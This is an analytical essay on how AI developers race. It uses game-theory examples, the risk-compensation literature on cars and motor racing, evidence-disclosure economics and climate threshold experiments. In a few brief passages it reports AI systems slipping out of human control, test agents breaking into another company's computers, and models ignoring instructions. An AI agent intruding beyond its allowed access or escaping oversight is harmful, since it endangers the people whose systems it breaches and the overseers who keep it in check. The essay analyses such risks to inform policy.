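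Trump's other remarks in autumn 2026 would be hard for a Chinese analyst to interpret. In September, he dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November, he didn't mind "guardrails" if they left the United States close to or ahead of China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI had bad elements that needed careful management, but he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). An analyst who relied mostly on the first remark would expect the United States to race no matter what China did. The second remark is consistent with an assurance game, in which the United States would accept limits if China did, but someone optimistic about AI risk could also have made it.

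Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could put humanity's survival at risk. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered this the strongest wording on the subject in any Chinese outlet of such authority.

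The essay is evidence against the view that Chinese leaders dismiss the danger, but a government that was behind and hoped to slow the front-runner could have published the same essay even if it were not worried. The essay would be more convincing if China also gave up something that an unworried competitor would want to keep.

Companies may misread each other too. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said many executives sound calmer in public than in private. If he is right, a rival that relied on their public statements would underestimate how worried they were, and could race because of that mistake, as the two developers at 30% did.

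Researchers could measure such mistakes directly by asking people at one developer, or officials in one country, to guess their rivals' estimate of the risk, then comparing those guesses with the rivals' confidential answers. In the surveys discussed earlier, researchers and forecasters gave their own estimates, which can't show how often rivals misjudge each other or whether they usually overestimate or underestimate each other's worry.

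## Do advances in safety make developers race harder?

Rivals that have learned to trust each other may still take more risk if the technology comes to look safer. A safety advance makes any speed less dangerous, which gives each developer a reason to go faster. When people respond to a safety gain by behaving more riskily, they cancel part or all of it. This is called risk compensation, and economists have argued about its size since the 1970s, mostly using data on cars.

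### Seat belts and racing cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars, including seat belts, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) concluded that changes in drivers' behaviour had cancelled almost all the benefit. The data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took less care.

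Later researchers mostly found less offsetting than Peltzman had. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers offset some of the gain, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. On ordinary roads, safety devices therefore seem to save lives even if drivers respond by taking more risks.

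Racing drivers seem to respond more to safety improvements than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. An online essay, *Notes on risk compensation*, describes the evidence from NASCAR, the American stock-car series, as especially strong. It suggests that people offset a safety gain most when being cautious had meant giving up a lot. Driving slightly faster may win a race, whereas speeding saves a commuter only a few minutes.

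AI developers resemble racing drivers in this respect. They also resemble Peltzman's motorists, because much of the harm from their risk-taking would fall on other people.

### A developer that spends safety on speed

An invented example shows how a safety advance can make a catastrophe more likely. It has one developer and no rivals. The developer picks a speed x between 0 and 1 and causes a catastrophe with probability kx, where k is the danger per unit of speed. If there is no catastrophe, it wins a prize worth 1 with probability x. If there is one, it gets no prize and loses 0.5. Its expected payoff is

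x(1 − kx) − 0.5kx,

which is highest at

x = (1 − 0.5k) ÷ 2k, or at full speed if this is more than 1.

With k = 1, the developer picks a speed of 0.25 and runs a 25% risk. Suppose safety researchers then cut k to 0.8. At the old speed the risk would fall to 20%, but the developer speeds up to 0.375, and the risk rises to 30%. The developer's expected payoff rises from 0.06 to 0.11, but anyone who would suffer in the catastrophe and has no share in the prize is worse off.

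The risk continues to rise as k falls, and peaks at 40% when k is 0.4. By then the developer is going at full speed, so further advances reduce the risk. The risk drops below its original 25% only when k is under 0.25, so safety researchers would have to remove more than three-quarters of the danger before anyone else was safer than at the start.

The more a developer fears a catastrophe, the more strongly it reacts to a safety advance. If it would lose L in a catastrophe, it accepts a risk of (1 − Lk)/2 until it reaches full speed. With L = 0, this risk is 50% whatever k is, so the developer speeds up just enough to cancel the safety gain. With L = 0.9, cutting k from 1 to 0.8 raises the risk from 5% to 14%, which is still below the 50% that the developer with L = 0 accepts.

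*Notes on risk compensation* reaches a similar result with a different formula for the risk. In its model, an AI company that considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe keeps the chance of survival at 37%, no matter how much safety work outsiders do. If the company considers life without AI better than a catastrophe, more safety work can lower the chance of survival. The essay compares this to aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once aircraft were safe enough for general use, further improvements made flying much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

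### Safety that exists only in the developer's mind

The developer in the example responds to its belief about k, which may be wrong. The table shows what happens if the developer believes in a safety advance that isn't real, or doesn't notice one that is.

| Actual k | Believed k | Speed | Risk the developer believes in | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 30% | 30% |
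| 1 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 30% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 20% |

The imaginary advance is the worst case. It also hurts the developer, whose true expected payoff falls from 0.06 to 0.05. Only the unnoticed advance reduces the risk. *Notes on risk compensation* therefore recommends, other things being equal, safety work that is more effective than people think. It notes that this is hard to arrange, because a developer usually has to know about a safety technique to use it.

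Developers could easily believe that safety has advanced when it hasn't. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past technological disasters, warns that people confuse better performance with better safety. For example, a language model that gets more facts right will mislead its users less often, but a developer can infer little from this about whether the model would resist correction. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* compares the problem to greenwashing and argues that a safety measure people greatly overrate may do net harm unless someone corrects the mistake.

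Developers may also disagree about how well a safety technique works. Suppose a technique actually cuts k from 1 to 0.9. A developer that judges it correctly picks a speed of 0.31 and runs a 27.5% risk. A developer that thinks it cuts k to 0.7 picks 0.46, and the true risk is about 42%. If the fastest developer sets the risk, the outcome depends on whichever developer rates the technique most highly, even if all the others judge it accurately. Each new technique therefore creates another opportunity for the unilateralist's curse.

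### When a rival is close behind

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this problem for competing AI companies in a 2022 working paper. According to Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, each company faces a curve that shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if there is no disaster, and so has a better chance of beating its rivals. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. Companies can then give up some of that safety for more performance.

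The effect of safety advances on total risk depends on how well the companies' systems already perform. If fear of a disaster is holding them well below the performance they could reach, competition can push them to raise performance until the added risk cancels the entire safety gain. If they are already at the point where more performance is prohibitively expensive, they can't respond this way, and every safety improvement reduces the risk. Small improvements may therefore not reduce total risk until the cost of making powerful systems safe has fallen far enough for companies to reach that point.

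In this model, a safety improvement can raise total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It also acknowledges that safety research might help companies build more powerful systems and so push the boundary outwards, a less favourable possibility that the model leaves out.

Adding a rival to the worked example produces the same pattern, though this extension is not part of Trager and colleagues' model. Suppose two developers compete, one or the other wins unless there is a catastrophe, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. The risk of catastrophe, R, is k times their average speed. If the two are level and one goes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises by a quarter of a percentage point. That matters only if there is no catastrophe, so the gain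 is 0.25(1 − R) hundredths of the prize. The risk also rises by 0.5% of R. In a catastrophe the developer would lose its half-share of the prize plus a further amount worth half the prize, so the expected loss from going faster is 0.5R hundredths of the prize. The gain and the loss are equal when R is one third.

The risk in this calculation doesn't depend on k, so a safety advance makes both developers faster but leaves the risk at 33% until they reach full speed. Until then, each developer's expected payoff is about 0.17 whatever k is, so the developers don't benefit from the advance either. If the race is more decisive, with each developer's chance of winning proportional to the square of its speed, the same calculation gives a risk of 50%.

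| Danger per unit of speed (k) | Risk with one developer | Risk with two rivals | Risk with two rivals in a more decisive race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Fiercer rivalry makes the race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. But with fiercer rivalry, safety research also starts to help sooner. In the decisive race, any k below 0.5 improves on the starting position, because the developers are already going as fast as they can.

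Stafford and colleagues find something similar in their model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In one calculation with fairly low enmity between the states, a state that hasn't fully mastered the technology won't deploy its most powerful version if each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using their most powerful technology already, and in that case making it safer reduces the danger.

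Stafford and colleagues give the real-world example of autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they fear horrific mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might change their minds. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety research until it can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer. To follow this advice, scientists would need to know how close rivals are to deploying the dangerous version anyway. If rivals have already decided to deploy it, withholding the research only leaves them with a more dangerous system.

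### How much of the gain would developers take back?

A more detailed model suggests that developers would offset only part of the safety gain by racing harder. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At first, the companies use half their computing power to make AI more capable and 5% for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% figure from another group's scenario and treats it as illustrative.

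If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But they would raise the share of their computing power used for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, the companies' reaction cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. This offset is closer to the later estimates for cars than to Peltzman's.

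Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, they all put the remaining 75% into capabilities and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to about 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. The audits can make development safer in the model, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

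Safety rules can also backfire without a race between developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists that adapt its system to particular uses. In this model, weak rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together.

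Developers might also use advances in capability to improve safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that capability research can increase the safety budget of a reasonable developer, meaning one that weighs safety against usefulness. The same tradeoff that wastes a safety advance can therefore make a capability advance less dangerous.

### Safety advances that reward waiting

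In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, faster progress in safety research makes firms more willing to hold back. Whether this contradicts the models of risk compensation, as it seems to, depends on what a safety advance does.

In this model, firms face danger only above a safety threshold, which rises at a fraction g of full racing speed. With the invented growth rates used earlier and g at one half, only racing is stable if the disaster rate is below 10% a year, and only pacing is stable if it is above 20%. Raising g to three-quarters lowers these cutoffs to 5% and 10%. At a disaster rate of 15%, firms could have settled into either racing or pacing before the change, but only pacing is stable after it.

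If researchers instead leave g at one half and cut the disaster rate from 15% to 8%, only racing is stable. A lower disaster rate makes it less risky for firms to outrun safety research, whereas a faster-rising threshold means they give up less by keeping level with it. Pacing firms do speed up when g rises, but this adds no danger because they are still at the threshold.

The one-developer example behaves the same way if only speed above a safe level, s, is dangerous. The risk is then k(x − s). With k fixed at 1, when s rises from 0 to 0.2, the developer speeds up from 0.25 to 0.35, but the risk falls from 25% to 15%. Once s reaches 0.5, the developer goes at the safe speed and runs no risk. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends this kind of safety work, which protects the moderately capable systems that developers were going to release anyway, without making far more powerful ones more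 tempting.

Gan's model includes both effects, which helps explain why its companies cancel only part of the safety gain by racing harder. Safety knowledge builds up over time in the model, so a company that waits has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. If safety research produced nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and the companies would have no safety reason to slow down.

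Fudenberg and Koh's result assumes that the threshold advances regardless of what the firms do and that everyone knows where it is. A mistake about its location would be dangerous. If the developer in the example thought s was 0.2 when it was really 0, it would choose a speed of 0.35 and believe the risk was 15% when it was actually 35%. Even in their model, if the disaster rate rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable when safety advances at almost full speed.

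### Have AI developers behaved this way?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, may be an example of risk compensation in AI. The method makes models more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is a conjecture, and the method could also have led to more powerful models just by making them more useful, which would not be risk compensation.

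Better evidence would come from a company's own release decisions. Its records might show that it had held a model back as too dangerous, then released it because a new safeguard had lowered its estimate of the risk. Even that would not show that the release had raised the total risk, because a strong safeguard could still leave everyone safer, as most of the studies of seat belts found.

One commenter on the essay doubts that the problem applies to AI yet, because companies can offset a safety gain by moving faster only if fear was slowing them down. If they are already going nearly as fast as they can, safety work is simply good. The essay's author agrees that there has been little restraint so far but thinks this may change as systems become more dangerous. The commenter adds that much safety research also helps people form a common picture of the risk, which could keep the most optimistic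 developer from pressing ahead while the others hold back.

An experiment offers indirect evidence on how people respond when a race becomes less dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play competing technology companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player ahead at the end won a prize. But a player who won or tied could lose all their earnings in a setback, which became more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

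Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often players chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 60% rather than 90%. If people respond to lower risk by racing harder, the players facing 60% should have chosen it more often. The players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Their rival's previous move mattered more. In an analysis of 338 participants, if the two players were level and one had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe by roughly 80 to 90%. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

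These patterns came from analyses the researchers had not planned, and the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a catastrophe that everyone shares. But it suggests how a safety advance could speed up a whole race even if most developers ignored it. One developer might speed up because of the advance, and the others might then speed up because their rival had.

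## Should sharing evidence of danger slow a race?

A safety advance can speed up a race by making the technology look safer. In the running example, evidence of danger can have the opposite effect, but only if it changes the mind of a developer that would otherwise have raced whatever its rival did.

### Who has to change their mind

Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 15% and a pessimist puts it at 30%. Both race, because the optimist is below the 21% racing threshold and the pessimist knows it. Then a test they both trust raises an alarm, which is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. This doubles each developer's odds of danger. The optimist's odds rise from 15:85 to 30:85, a risk of 26%, and the pessimist's estimate rises to 46%. Each would now hold back if it expected the other to.

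The developers may still race. At 26%, the former optimist expects 0.11 from racing and −0.19 from holding back if its rival races, so it has to be about 76% sure that the pessimist will hold back before it does too. The pessimist has to be only 31% sure that the optimist will hold back. The alarm has made mutual restraint possible, but the developers still need a way to reach it, such as a pause that each can verify.

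If the optimist starts at 5%, the same alarm raises its estimate to only 9.5%, and it keeps racing. The pessimist is much more worried than before, but it races too because it knows the optimist will. To bring this optimist to the threshold, evidence would have to be about five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Two independent alarms of the original strength would raise its estimate to only 17%, and a third would raise it to 30%. Alarms from tests with a common flaw would raise its estimate less, and an optimist that interprets alarms differently from its rival might hardly react to them.

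More evidence can also help developers that are already above the threshold but distrust each other. An alarm that raises both developers' estimates of catastrophe risk from 30% to 46% halves the trust they need, from 62% to 31%.

An alarm can slow the race only if both developers know about it. If only the 15% optimist sees it, the pessimist races because it still expects the optimist to race, and the optimist's best reply is to race too. The optimist then has a selfish reason to publish the alarm, since mutual restraint would raise its own payoff from 0.11 to 0.50.

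### Reassurance spreads too

Suppose that two developers are holding back because each sees a 30% chance that the technology is dangerous. Both then see a clean test result that is twice as likely if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous. Their estimates fall to about 18%, below the threshold, and both start racing.

Nobody can know in advance whether a test will point to more danger or less. Suppose a test raises an alarm two-thirds of the time if the danger is real and one-third of the time if it isn't. A developer that thinks the danger has a 15% chance of being real should expect a 38% chance of an alarm, which would raise its estimate to 26%. A clean result would lower its estimate to 8%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 15%, as it must be for any consistent forecaster.

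The table shows what happens if two developers with the same estimate run this test and publish the result. For simplicity, it assumes that racing ends in catastrophe if and only if the danger is real, and that developers above the threshold manage to hold back.

| Both developers' starting estimate | Chance of catastrophe without the test | Chance of catastrophe with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
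| 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 30% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The test helps developers whose initial estimates of the risk are between about 12% and 21%, because an alarm prevents a race. Developers with estimates between 21% and 35% are worse off with the test, because a clean result leads them to race when they otherwise wouldn't. At 30%, the test lowers each developer's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.35, so both would be better off if they agreed not to run it.

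The running example understates the value of reassuring evidence, however. In it, careful development produces the same prize as racing, so nobody gains by learning that it is safe to go faster. If speed brought medicines years earlier, for instance, learning this would be valuable. But the example does show that developers can commit to sharing all evidence without committing to slow down.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team found that ignition was improbable, which reassured it enough to go ahead with the first test explosion, though Teller and others stayed worried until it was over.

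Developers that disagree can both want to run a test, because each expects the result to support its own view. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves that if two people agree about what each result would mean, each expects the evidence to move the other towards their own view. With the test above, a pessimist whose estimate is 30% expects the optimist's to rise from 15% to 15.9% on average, while the optimist expects the pessimist's to fall to 28.6%. The more informative the test, the larger the shift each expects in the other.

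Both developers also expect the test to narrow the gap between them, although a particular result can widen it. An alarm widens the gap from 15 points to 20, yet it is the result that makes mutual restraint possible, because moving the optimist over the threshold matters more than getting the two to agree.

Reassurance would still spread under a rule that developers publish alarming results and keep clean ones private. If everyone knew that a developer had run a test and would have to publish an alarming result, they would infer from its silence that the result was clean.

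### Will developers publish bad results?

Developers that are free to choose may prefer the opposite policy, publishing clean results and hiding alarms. According to a well-known argument in economics, this shouldn't work either. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer should assume the missing information is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Economists call this unravelling, and Kartik and colleagues also credit the idea to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

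Suppose four developers' models fail a safety test 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. Customers know these four figures but not which developer each belongs to. If no developer publishes its figure, customers assume each model fails 25% of the time, so the developer at 10% gains by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 30% for the other three, so the developer at 20% publishes, and then the one at 30%. Customers can then infer that the last developer's rate is 40%, even if it stays silent.

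Real sellers often stay silent anyway, and why they do is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. For example, a thorough safety report takes staff time and may reveal research methods, so a developer with middling results might not publish one. Customers then can't be sure that a silent developer has something terrible to hide.

Outsiders may also not know whether a developer has any results to publish. A developer usually can't prove that it never ran a test, so one that hides an alarm can look like one that ran no test. Suppose a developer is known to hide alarms from the test above, and its rival puts the risk at 15%. If the rival is sure that the test took place, silence is as informative as an alarm and raises the rival's estimate to 26%. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that it took place, silence raises the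 estimate to 18%, still below the threshold. Silence raises the estimate above the threshold only if the rival is more than about 75% sure that the developer ran the test. Developers could remove this doubt by announcing their safety tests before running them.

Finally, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable. Those who withheld it predicted the other side's reactions accurately on average. Many participants on the other side trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets little such feedback about catastrophic AI risk, because a hidden warning may have no visible consequence until it is too late.

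Penalties for concealment can help, and Kartik and colleagues find that they work better when several parties hold evidence. A developer that risks a fine to hide an alarm hopes people will think its system is safer than it is. But it expects other developers' evidence to bring people closer to the truth on average, which makes hiding the alarm less worthwhile. Each developer's disclosure thus encourages the others to disclose. One penalty the paper cites is the $70 million fine that Honda received in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims to the American road safety regulator.

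If the main obstacle to sharing evidence is the cost of publishing, adding sources can make each developer share less. A developer that stays silent to save money has results somewhat better than people assume, and it expects evidence from others to correct that impression for free. In Kartik and colleagues' model, this effect can be strong enough that the audience learns less after another source joins. Regulators who want developers to share evidence should make publishing cheap as well as punish concealment, although lowering the cost of publishing can occasionally backfire when there are several sources.

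### Why rivals discount a warning

A developer wants customers and regulators to believe that its own system is safe, but it may want its rivals to believe that the technology is dangerous. For example, if each racer adds its own danger, a rival that estimates the danger at 20% will race, but a warning that raises its estimate to 33% will make it hold back. That would leave a larger share of the prize to whoever issued the warning.

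Such a warning is therefore as hard to trust as a claim to be worried. Suppose an optimistic developer that puts the risk at 15% hears from a rival that the test above has raised an alarm. If it thinks the chance that the rival would have announced an alarm even after a clean result is one in four, its estimate rises to just under the threshold. If it thinks the chance is one in two, its estimate rises only to 18%. In both cases it keeps racing, even if the warning is true.

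Rivals don't need to discount evidence in this way if they can check it themselves. A developer could let rivals rerun a test, or give an outside evaluator access to the system. Kartik and colleagues show that good outside evidence also discourages exaggeration. In a second version of their model, the sender can falsify its information, but doing so lowers its payoff. The better the independent information, the more the sender expects it to correct a false impression, and the less the sender gains by creating one.

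A warning, like a show of restraint, is more believable if the developer gives something up to back it, such as the revenue from a model that it calls unsafe and withholds.

### When proof of danger is also an advertisement

The most persuasive evidence that AI is dangerous is often a demonstration of a dangerous capability. A system that breaks into well-defended computers, for instance, is alarming but valuable to an army or an intelligence agency. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states competing over a technology have reason to hide their progress because even a proof of concept can intensify competition.

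This can cancel the effect of the warning. Suppose an alarm raises the optimist's risk estimate in the running example from 15% to 26%, but the demonstration behind it also convinces both developers that the prize is worth 2 instead of 1. The harm from a catastrophe, apart from the lost prize, stays at 1. The racing threshold rises from 21% to 0.8/2.8, or 29%, so the optimist still races. Raising the prize's value by about 60% would have been enough. A warning is therefore more likely to slow a race if it reveals a failure of control, such as a model that ignores its instructions, than if it reveals a new capability.

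Evidence about who is ahead has a different effect because it changes what developers expect to gain by neglecting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states that trade safety for performance. When each can see the other's capability, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. Openness makes the race safer on balance unless small leads are nearly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and is riskier near the end of its development.

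The researchers illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that the Soviets were further along than it had thought, and it hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. Secrecy made the missile race worse. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States raced to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

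AI developers would find it harder to learn their relative positions from disclosure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two rivals could look at the same published results and each conclude that it was ahead, or that it was behind.

### Ten players and a threshold

None of this shows how people behave when they face a shared catastrophe. The closest experiments come from research on climate change. In them, a group has to pay to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students and put them in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of a game. The students didn't know that the game was about the climate.

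Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip that anyone contributed earned each player €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost more money, which could come out of a separate €20 that they couldn't spend. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

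In the first version, the group needed 150 chips and each player would lose €15 if it fell short. In the second, the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20. In the third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. In every uncertain version, a spinning wheel determined the uncertain values after the players had contributed.

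| What the players knew | Average contribution | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 chips | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| Threshold only | 156 chips | All ten avoided catastrophe |
| Loss only | 77 chips | None avoided it; one had a 7% chance |
| Neither | 80 chips | None avoided it; three had a 9–20% chance |

When the threshold is known, one player's contribution can determine whether catastrophe happens. If everybody else gives 15 chips, a player who gives ten saves €5 but causes a catastrophe that costs each player €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so they would all be better off if everyone kept buying, but no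 individual has a selfish reason to.

Uncertainty also made players less likely to keep their pledges. Almost all players (98%) contributed at least what they had pledged when the threshold was known. When it was unknown, players proposed higher targets for the group, but about four in five contributed less than they had pledged. Many said they had used their proposals to encourage others to give.

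*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) later measured how precisely people need to know the threshold, in an experiment with 500 students and the same payoffs. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, the last chip needed for complete safety reduces that player's expected loss by €15/R. Buying it is worthwhile only if R is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

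| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 to 20, as the theory predicted. Narrowing the range from 100 to 30 removed much of the uncertainty but did not help any group avoid catastrophe.

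Better evidence usually arrives after people have begun to act. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of such late evidence with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. Players in groups that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned a narrower range.

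To compare the versions fairly, Hurlstone and colleagues counted the groups that contributed at least $120. Among groups that knew the threshold, 90% did, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised the share only to 40%, while one that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the share to 70%. With ten groups in each version, the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance, but the narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower warning reached the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

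A vague threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

### Would a known danger line restrain AI developers?

The equivalent for AI would be a level of capability above which a system could escape human control. If these results applied to AI, researchers could slow a race more by finding that level than by better estimating how bad the consequences would be. A developer that knew its next step would cause a catastrophe would have a strong reason to stop.

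But the experiments probably understate how much the size of the damage matters. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was about twice what a player could save by not contributing, so learning the exact loss would not have changed anyone's best choice. In the running example, by contrast, the racing threshold falls as the harm grows, so evidence that a disaster would be far worse than developers thought could matter a great deal.

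The finding that a known threshold supports cooperation also depends on conditions that don't hold among AI developers. All the players accepted the experimenters' figures, whereas developers disagree about where the danger begins and whether a sharp threshold exists. A player who held back chips saved a few euros without taking anyone else's share, but a developer that breaks a pause may win the whole market, which makes cheating more tempting and trust harder to build. On the other hand, there are fewer frontier developers than there were players in each of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, so each developer's choice is more likely to be decisive.

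The finding that uncertainty undermines cooperation carries over to AI developers more convincingly, because their rivalry and disagreement would make cooperation even harder. If developers are warned only that danger lies somewhere ahead, they could call for restraint, promise less than they think is needed and then do less than they promised. I would expect this even from developers that sincerely fear a catastrophe.

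Evidence of where the safety threshold lies could also come too late to slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, two firms that are level with each other pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it. Each further step adds at most as much danger as the last, so once firms are far above the threshold, going further may change the risk very little. Evidence that they were already far above it could therefore persuade them that a pause was no longer worthwhile.

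Governments could set their own limit, for example by banning systems that can copy themselves without permission. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because a political one would not have been credible. Crossing a political threshold doesn't automatically cause a disaster, so governments need to attach penalties to it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If those restrictions cost a country more than it would gain by free riding, it will want to join as long as enough others do, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

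## Did evidence of danger slow the leading developers in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, frontier developers had not agreed on a threshold for when AI becomes too dangerous. In July, they got striking evidence of danger when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Over the following months, the heads of most leading developers said publicly that the industry should slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their training, but only by weeks, and developers in both the United States and China kept releasing new models.

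Developers' statements should be considered separately from their actions, because a worried developer may still race if its rival does, and any developer can call for a slowdown without having changed its mind about the risk.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

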